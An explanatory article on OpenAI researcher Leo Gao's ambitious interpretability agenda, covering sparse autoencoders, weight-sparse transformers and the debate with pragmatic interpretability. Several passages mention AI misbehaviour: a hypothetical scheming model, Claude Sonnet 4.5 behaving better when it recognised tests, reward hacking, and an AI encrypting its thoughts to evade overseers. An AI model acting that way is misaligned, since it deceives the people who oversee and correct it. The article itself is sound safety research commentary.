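# Leo Gao and OpenAI's sparse-circuits research: can language models be fully understood?

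## What does Leo Gao mean by fully understanding a model?

Leo Gao is a researcher at OpenAI who works on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from the parts inside it. He wants the explanation to be complete, an aim he calls ambitious mechanistic interpretability, and he has pursued it in two main projects. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal state into a long list of candidate concepts. In 2025 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models with most of their connections removed, for the paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Many researchers who share his worries about AI think the aim is a mistake and favour pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever partial insight helps with a concrete safety problem.

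### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a very long arithmetic procedure. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that developers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviour.

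Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, while blocks of neurons called MLPs work on each token separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

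Single neurons rarely have a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay history of the field, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

A circuit is a set of nodes (small parts of the model) and the edges between them that carries out one behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching parts off, for example by fixing a part at its average activation (mean ablation). The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and necessary if the behaviour fails when they ablate the circuit itself. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model really computes. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of faithfulness,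 in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation leaves something out.

### Gao's argument

Gao made his case in a short essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, on 5 December 2025. When a reader took it as a sign of OpenAI's strategy, he replied that it was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of the company's interpretability team. OpenAI uses similar but more guarded language. It describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to completely reverse engineer a model's computations, but says this has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. It calls the sparse-circuits project "a very ambitious bet".

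One of his two reasons is diagnosis. Very different explanations can predict the same outward behaviour. Gao's example is scheming, where a model behaves well only while it waits for an opportunity, and so may pass every test that an honest model passes. He compares testing from outside to debugging with print statements, where a programmer prints a few values, reruns the program and learns a few bits each time. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

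The debugger analogy works up to a point. A debugger helps because the programmer already knows the language and the variables have names. Researchers can already see a neural network's whole state, down to the last number, but they lack the names, and the dispute is over whether a complete set of names exists.

His other reason is that understanding should outlast the models it came from. Gao expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can) to look very different from current systems. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, much as a program fixed by changing settings at random tends to break again. Someone who knows why a method works can at least tell which changes would make it fail. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

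None of this says what would count as full understanding. Gao concedes that he has no watertight definition and argues that the field can do without one for now, as AI developers have made rapid progress on benchmarks without agreeing on what AGI is. He proposes to measure progress in two ways:

- **Feature quality.** A feature is a unit of the model's internal representation that might match a concept. Researchers write an explanation of when the feature activates, use the explanation alone to predict its activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. A correct and complete explanation leaves performance unchanged.
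- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers propose a circuit for some behaviour and apply causal scrubbing or a successor to it. If the circuit is truly necessary and sufficient, performance again holds up.

Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone has devised. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and make progress by moving to stricter ones over time. He thinks incentives work against this, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may report a circuit that looks no more impressive than last year's. He proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

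Gao presents all this as evidence that the field has good feedback loops, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. A test that every method fails completely cannot rank the methods or show how far off success is, and the weaker tests can do so only if progress on them leads towards passing the strong one. His concrete evidence is a comparison with a well-known 2022 study, which explained how a small model picks out the right name in a sentence. Its circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. The 2025 sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter ablation test. But those are new models that his team built to be legible, as he acknowledges in a footnote, and he can only guess that the technique will extend to existing ones. He also grants that neurons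 picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated.

Better measures, and steady work to improve scores on them, could first produce an "interpretable GPT-1", a fully understood model at the level of OpenAI's first GPT of 2018. Studying it would show which patterns recur inside language models, and researchers could use those patterns to build cheaper methods for an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. On this view, a method can matter even if it never scales. Gao values sparse circuits at this early stage because they impose few preconceptions about what researchers will find. In a forum post announcing the 2025 paper, he named a more distant target, a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, and said it could help dramatically in developing a general theory of cognition. In the same post, he ruled out using the method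 to train frontier models directly because it would be too expensive.

Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but he argues that research is the place to take big risks and that few successes would be as valuable as this one.

### Why Google DeepMind's team gave up the aim

A few days before Gao's essay appeared, a Google DeepMind team that had once shared his aim explained why it had dropped it. Neel Nanda, one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability, leads the team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues describe their year-long move away from complete reverse-engineering and call on other researchers to follow.

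Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it measured a rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the activations produced by a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted this "steering vector" while the tests ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. This method did not require a deep understanding of the model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this task.

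The example also slightly supports Gao's view. Nanda's team notes that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour rather than uncovered it. The team doubts that this happened, but outward behaviour is ambiguous on questions like this, and a debugger would help.

Better opportunities were part of the motive for the pivot. Models now show evaluation awareness, reward hacking and hints of scheming, so researchers can study directly problems that were hypothetical a few years ago. Disappointment was the other part, and the team lists the obstacles that it thinks keep near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach:

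- Superposition, which may spread a concept across several layers as well as several neurons.
- Long chains of sampled text, conversations and tool calls, which make the algorithm to be explained much more complicated than a single pass through the network.
- Approximation error in sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which shows no sign of going away.
- Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher switches one part off, so that ablation gives a muddied answer.
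- The cost of models that are interpretable by design, which nobody has shown how to bring down far enough for frontier use.

The list reflects a suspicion by Nanda's team that a model has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded on the legible part but made little progress on the tail. Nanda's team is content to ignore the tail or put bounds on it, but Gao can't do that because a complete explanation has to include it.

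The two camps also disagree about evidence. Nanda's team wants every project judged on a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal. One example is extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team would judge ambitious work the same way instead of by approximation error, because nobody knows what a lower but still nonzero error is worth. That objection applies to Gao's two measures. The team also does not regard toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small as a reliably useful place to start, because findings there may be quirks that do not generalise. This second objection applies to Gao's staged plan, since an interpretable GPT-1 would also be a tiny language model.

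Different timelines explain some of the difference. The team wants results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. It also expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, which somewhat weakens Gao's argument about durable knowledge. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead because the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI.

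The team's written position is milder than the word "dead" suggests. Asked whether they are just giving up, its members answer "Maybe?", then say that in a strictly technical sense they are. But they do not call ambitious work useless or ask for it to stop, and they cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. They think the marginal researcher will do more good on task-driven work. Someone could agree with them and still be glad that Gao is continuing his work.

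### Is there a human-sized explanation to find?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott had raised a more basic objection in May 2025. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argued that the goal contains a contradiction, because researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to work with. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If someone could, that would suggest the model was needlessly large. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the edge cases, where the danger often lies.

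They class AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering. They also cite past research. Researchers found a striking pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they changed the dataset. Google DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

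It is unfair to require that an explanation fit in a paragraph. No engineer could describe an operating system in a paragraph either, yet engineers understand operating systems by knowing the overall design and looking up the rest. This reply doesn't answer the point about edge cases, which matches what Nanda's team says about the messy tail. On interpretability's track record, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that critics overlook real successes, such as better sequence models that came from discovering a particular kind of attention head. His examples rebut the charge that interpretability has produced nothing. But in all of them a partial insight proved useful, so they support Nanda's position at least as well as Gao's.

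The leading comment under Gao's essay also challenges the looser kind of understanding, in which a person looks things up as needed. If full understanding means that a particular person can answer any question about the model without handing it to another system, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI models absorb much of that detail, and no human can contain it all. Even if the person can take a long time over each question and load only the relevant details, being certain of the answer still requires the whole model, because they must show that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. A weaker goal is to get answers that are much more robust than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to have more hope for this version, but self-repair and "negative heads" (attention heads that work against the answer the model ends up giving) make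 it hard in practice. The commenter also questions why this weaker goal should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

The same commenter likes most of the research Gao wants to do, and thinks much of it is more likely than pragmatic work to carry over to very different AI systems. The commenter mainly objects to making a slogan out of a goal that is probably impossible. So the two disagree more about the goal than about which experiments to run next.

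Another commenter defended ambitious interpretability on the grounds that it should ultimately be more useful than many pragmatic safety methods. Those methods find a signal of bad behaviour and optimise against it, which can make the signal disappear while the behaviour stays. The commenter argues that with ambitious interpretability, developers who know what went wrong can correct it at the root, and that a deeper explanation may be harder for a model to evade under the same optimisation pressure. A third participant thought this understated the danger, because in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts and leave overseers nothing to inspect.

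The defender argued that the work might arrive in time because some research agendas are reasonably promising, AGI may be more than a few years off, and automation could help. The defender counted an agenda as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort and a great deal of AI labour, even if it looks very limited today.

These replies make a decent case that full understanding would be worth having. They give less reason to think it is attainable, and they do not answer the commenter who asked what the phrase means. Automated labour makes that question more pressing, because AI systems may produce explanations that only AI systems can understand. Some researchers accept this. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from the same month, proposes training specialised AI assistants and letting an assistant, instead of a person, have the complete understanding of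 the model. People would then have to trust the assistant, which the leading comment had ruled out.

### A definition that someone can test

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, responded to the debate with a definition. Its paper *AlgZoo* proposes that explaining a model means deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. To judge whether the explanation is complete, the researchers add up its surprise in bits. Every check that could have come out otherwise adds to the total, and so does any remaining gap between the estimate and the measured accuracy. By this definition, the model is fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to produce it. Any excess is coincidence that the explanation has not accounted for.

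The smallest worked example from ARC's researchers has 10 parameters. It takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and outputs which is the second-largest. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and in each the difference between the model's two output scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with both coefficients positive. In four regions, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in $2^{11}$. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks on the weights account for 14 bits, the four comparisons for 4 and the two near-equalities for about 22, for a total of about 40. The researchers think training plausibly needed about that much selection, so they are fairly comfortable calling this full understanding.

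The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one that its researchers studied closely has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its sixteen hidden neurons approximately compute, mostly running maxima of the inputs seen so far, but got stuck on the rest, most of which have denser connections. In his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* at the end of August 2026, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully. ARC's standard is stricter than any Gao has applied to his circuits, so the failure does not refute him. But it suggests that an interpretable GPT-1, with over a hundred million parameters, would be a long way off if "interpretable" meant meeting ARC's standard.

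ARC's leadership nonetheless thinks the aim is coherent. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano announced his return as executive director and argued that neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complicated. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have met, so he thinks it very likely that a frontier model has an explanation too. He puts the chance that anyone can find it with a reasonable amount of effort at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He says ambitious mechanistic interpretability is quite similar to ARC's agenda and people should analyse it in the same way, though he considers ARC's approach significantly more likely to succeed.

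## What did OpenAI's 2024 sparse autoencoders achieve, and what did they leave unexplained?

Eighteen months before his essay, Gao was working on how to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on large models, a narrower problem than full understanding. If each neuron serves several concepts, researchers need other units to interpret a model, and in 2024 they favoured the ones SAEs provide. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope it matches one concept. Because SAEs were difficult to train, researchers had mostly trained small ones on small models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found a recipe that worked on GPT-4, which was then a frontier model and is now several generations old.

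### A dictionary with a fixed budget

The autoencoder takes $x$, the residual stream vector for one token at one layer. An encoder gives each of $n$ latents a score. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies each surviving latent's direction by its score and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

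Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. This objective doesn't measure whether the entries correspond to concepts. Researchers hope that they will, because the network can use only a few entries for each activation.

Suppose $x = (3, 1, 2)$, with four latents, $k = 2$ and no offset. The latents have directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with $x$, giving 3, 1, 2 and 2.2. TopK keeps the first and fourth latents, so $z = (3, 0, 0, 2.2)$ and the decoder returns $(3, 1.32, 1.76)$. The squared error is $0.32^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.16$. Keeping the first and third latents would have given $(3, 0, 2)$, with an error of 1. The fourth latent is useful because it approximates a combination of the second and third directions that would otherwise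 take two latents.

Earlier SAEs set negative scores to zero and added a penalty, $\lambda\|z\|_1$, proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. This L1 penalty pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be large. If a latent's correct value is 3, training minimises $(3-z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best $z$ is $3 - \lambda/2$, which is always too low. Researchers also had to tune $\lambda$ by trial and error to get the sparsity they wanted. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, so it needs no penalty. In tests on GPT-2 small, it reconstructed activations better than the L1 version at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with scale. However, it uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, regardless of the token's complexity, which the team thought was probably suboptimal.

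Large dictionaries had another problem, dead latents, which stop activating during training and waste capacity. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss, which trains the best-scoring dead latents (typically 512) to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. The auxiliary loss increased computation by about 10%. In the largest autoencoder, only 7% of latents were dead.

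### How much of GPT-4 survived

That autoencoder had 16 million latents, and the team trained it on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Smaller versions let them fit a scaling law for the error that remains after training to convergence:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. The Greek letters are constants that the team fitted to its GPT-4 autoencoders. With their fitted values and $k = 32$, the law is roughly $L = 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$. The first term shrinks by about 11% each time the dictionary size $n$ doubles, but the 0.20 stays fixed. If the fit holds beyond the sizes tested, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained at that sparsity.

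The team was initially unsure whether there should be such a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. The difference matters for Gao's aim because a complete explanation can leave out noise but not structure. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as those autoencoders grow.

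To test how much the reconstruction error matters, the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones and measured how well it predicted text. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual metric, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this metric, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly. The team preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructed activations, and found that it was 10% of GPT-4's.

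Prediction improves slowly with compute, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 kept only a tenth of its ability. But the substitution, made at a single layer, lost the improvement that GPT-4 had gained from the other nine tenths of its compute.

The team also tested the latents directly, because low reconstruction error was not their goal in itself. An infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible vector its own latent, but it wouldn't explain anything. For 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, the team looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Latents did better than raw residual channels, and larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones. In GPT-2 small, they switched latents off one at a time and measured how much of the output vocabulary was affected over the next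 tokens. The effective share of the vocabulary affected was 10–14% for a latent, compared with 60% for a residual channel.

Many latents looked meaningful. Some in GPT-4 activated on the same concept in several languages, and others on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. When the team set a profanity latent in GPT-2 small to negative values, the model swore much less.

However, looking meaningful is weak evidence that a feature has been explained correctly. The paper describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An automated grader still gives a high score to an explanation that covers every "stop". The team therefore used a method that takes little compute, builds explanations from short token patterns with wildcards, and checks them for both false positives and misses. It can express only very simple patterns. The team conceded that a large fraction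 of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning, and hoped that better techniques and more scale would fix this.

Gao seems to have become more critical of the TopK work since. According to a listener's notes on a reading-group talk he gave, he faulted it for failing to check that a latent's label matches its meaning. A latent for dogs on jetskis would pass as a "dog" latent, because all its strongest examples contain dogs.

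### Are the latents real, and are they useful?

Later tests found that training the same SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds can produce substantially different dictionaries. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. Frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. More data may not help much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study that included the small model Pythia-160M, ten times as much data raised one measure of preserved performance only from 0.972 to 0.977. Good performance also did not guarantee reproducible latents.

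A mathematical reason to expect this is that dictionary learning is guaranteed to recover the true directions, if there are any, only when they are nearly perpendicular. The directions in language models probably overlap too much for that guarantee to hold. In the four-latent example, the vector $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ is exactly the fourth latent, but it is also exactly 0.6 of the second plus 0.8 of the third. Both descriptions stay within the limit of two latents and have zero error, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

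Sparsity can also distort the latents an autoencoder learns. A latent for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Anyone using the general latent as a detector would miss those cases. This defect, called feature absorption, would be serious in a latent meant to detect deception.

SAEs also have a mixed record in practice. Barez and colleagues find that when researchers know which concept they want and have labelled examples, simpler supervised methods often beat SAEs at detecting the concept and steering the model with it. One such method is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs beat random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

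Defenders of SAEs reply that some of the bad results came from bad labels for the latents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that latents steer a model far better when researchers choose the labels by a different method, matching a baseline that uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. The paper grants that SAEs are not the panacea people once took them for. This is a fair defence of their usefulness, but a latent can steer behaviour well without being a unit that the model computes with. SAEs also still have a clear advantage over probes because they can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

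Other researchers fine-tune the language model together with its SAE and push the latents' directions towards being perpendicular. This makes the dictionary easier to identify, but they are then explaining a model they have changed.

### From latents to the steps between them

Even a perfect dictionary would list only what the model represents at one point in the network. It would not show how the latents at one layer produce those at the next, which are the steps that make up a circuit. These steps are hard to trace with SAEs because a typical latent is spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function.

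Transcoders are designed to avoid this problem. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, using a wider layer in which few latents are active. Because the transcoder approximates the block's computation, researchers can follow a latent's effect through the block. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

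Anthropic built its circuit-tracing method on a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with these latents. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones.

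Half is too low for a faithful account, so the team builds a corrected copy for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model, and add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes". The copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effects between latents are linear. The team draws these effects as edges in an attribution graph and prunes the weak ones. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ times a weight. When the prompt contains "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, the graph runs from the three remaining words, through latents for their first letters, to the output "DAG".

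Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations have replicated and extended the method, as they describe on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools. But an exact match on one prompt is weak evidence that the mechanism is right, since the error nodes guarantee the match. A better test is to disturb both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found reasonable agreement one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Error nodes can also hide important parts of the mechanism. When the team traced a model's refusal of a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

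In their 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues name two shortcomings in particular, one of which is the handling of attention. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention pattern as given.

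Anthropic has partly addressed this. A head's attention score, before normalisation, is a product of the vectors at two positions, $x_q^\top W x_k$. If each vector is a sum of latents, the score splits into a sum of contributions from pairs of latents. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to show that the relevant heads attended partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents in those heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names. But they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate. How much a head attends to one position also depends on its scores at the others, and the method can't automatically explain why those scores were lower. Gao's team adds that the computation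 is usually spread over too many heads to give a simple circuit. Later work has tried other methods. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, for example, traces attention without a replacement model.

The other shortcoming is that weights that hold for every prompt are hard to interpret. Researchers can compute a fixed "global weight" between any two latents by comparing the direction one writes with the direction the other reads, but millions of latents share the same residual stream, so latents that are never active together can still have large weights between them. Many of the strongest connections to a latent for naming a game had no clear relation to games. Filtering by which latents activate together removes much of this interference, but it can also discard real connections in which one latent suppresses another. Researchers therefore need a separate analysis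 for each prompt to find clean circuits, and combining these analyses does not yet explain the model as a whole.

Making the dictionaries bigger may not help. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no single latent was active on all of them. Larger transcoders seemed to have narrower latents. In the talk, Gao reportedly made the same point about dictionary size, and added that allowing more active latents eventually removes the bottleneck that makes them meaningful. His main complaint was that the connections between one layer's latents and the next's are still dense, whereas related concepts in the world seem to have only a few links each.

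*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a forum post, describes an attempt to impose sparse connections on the replacement. Many of the connections were interpretable, but the replacement still used the original model's attention patterns and sometimes missed the directions that mattered for the computation. Gao's team instead imposed sparsity on the language model's own weights.

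## How is a weight-sparse transformer built, and are its circuits real?

In a dense model, each neuron has thousands of connections, nearly all of them nonzero. OpenAI describes its 2025 project as a bet on training a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. A neuron that reads from and writes to so few residual channels can't easily spread a concept across hundreds of them.

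Gao explains in a forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, why he sets weights to zero instead of using another method to get sparse connections between concepts. If a weight is exactly zero, the two parts it would have joined can't interact through it, so the interference that clutters the connections between transcoder latents can't arise. Gao calls the need to train new models a downside, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

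### Training on a budget of connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code they had generated with versions of GPT-4. The dataset has 35 billion tokens, of which 10 billion are simple and repetitive so that interesting circuits might appear in small models.

As in ordinary training, each step starts with an optimiser called AdamW adjusting the weights to improve next-token prediction. The training code then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero. If it kept two weights, $(0.9, -0.05, 0.3, -1.2)$ would become $(0.9, 0, 0, -1.2)$. The optimiser still updates the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to displace another.

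Training starts with a fully dense model and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stays nonzero. The limit on nonzero weights also covers the token embeddings, so the team can widen a model without adding nonzero weights. Activation sparsity is much milder, with about 1 in 4 activations nonzero at each node location. One part, a table of which token tends to follow which, stays dense because it is easy to understand and means those frequencies don't have to be stored in the sparse weights.

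### Finding the circuit for a task

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, it must decide whether `in` or a colon comes next in a `for` or `while` loop. In another, it must infer from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing.

To find the circuit for a task, the team gives every node an on/off switch, which has the same setting for every prompt and every token. Switching a node off means mean ablation. There are far too many combinations to try, so the algorithm learns the switches by gradient descent. Each switch depends on a hidden number and is on when that number is positive. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so training borrows the gradient of a smooth curve. It minimises

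$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}.$$

The team then looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of $e^{-0.15}$, or about 86%. Before measuring the loss, the team rescales and shifts the circuit's final outputs, because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated. The team says it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled in general.

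Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. When the team deleted a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the model alone, performance on the task collapsed.

For a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse next-token prediction. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, and if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the circuits get smaller and prediction improves. The team has not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Longer training improved prediction but generally made the circuits bigger.

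### Closing a string

A small circuit could still be impossible to understand, so the team interpreted three by hand. They chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a researcher-day on each.

The clearest circuit closes strings. In code such as `print('hello')`, the model reads the bracket and opening quote as one token, and must later choose between `')` and `")`. It does so with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

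1. The embedding of the opening token marks single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those channels. One, the "quote detector", is positive for either kind of quote. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Each writes its result to a residual channel of its own.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening quote, and the classifier as the information to copy from it.
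4. The head writes what it has copied to a fifth residual channel at the final token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

The third step relies on the standard attention formula. The final token has a query $q$, and each token $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head outputs

$$\sum_i \frac{e^{qk_i}}{\sum_j e^{qk_j}}\, v_i.$$

The query is a positive constant, the key comes from the quote detector, and the value comes from the type classifier. Suppose $qk_i$ is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then gets $e^6/(e^6+9)$, or 98%, of the attention, so the output is close to that token's value.

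The counts add up if each neuron reads both embedding channels. The MLP has two reads, two neurons and two writes, and the head has two reads, a query, a key, a value and one write, which makes 12 nodes. Four edges lead into the neurons and two lead out. In the head, one edge supplies the key, one supplies the value and one carries the result out, which brings the total to nine. The query needs no edge because it is constant.

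The team checked that last simplification by fixing the query at a constant on ordinary code, which barely changed the model's loss. It also found that some nodes have the same meaning outside the task. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though the team chose it as an especially good example. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so this circuit accounts for fewer than a quarter of their connections.

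### Counting brackets, and fooling the counter

The second task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends equally to every token, so it outputs the detector's average over the whole context, and the model uses this average, rather than a count of open brackets, as the nesting depth. A second head turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer by activating only when it is high enough.

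To see the weakness, suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head activates when the average exceeds 0.15.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

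Gao's team predicted two errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list as if it were nested. A long enough nested list made even the unpruned model and similar dense models output a single bracket. The errors closely tracked the activation of the residual channel that stores the average, which is good evidence that the full model works this way. The failure on long lists alone would be weak evidence, because models can fail on long inputs for many reasons.

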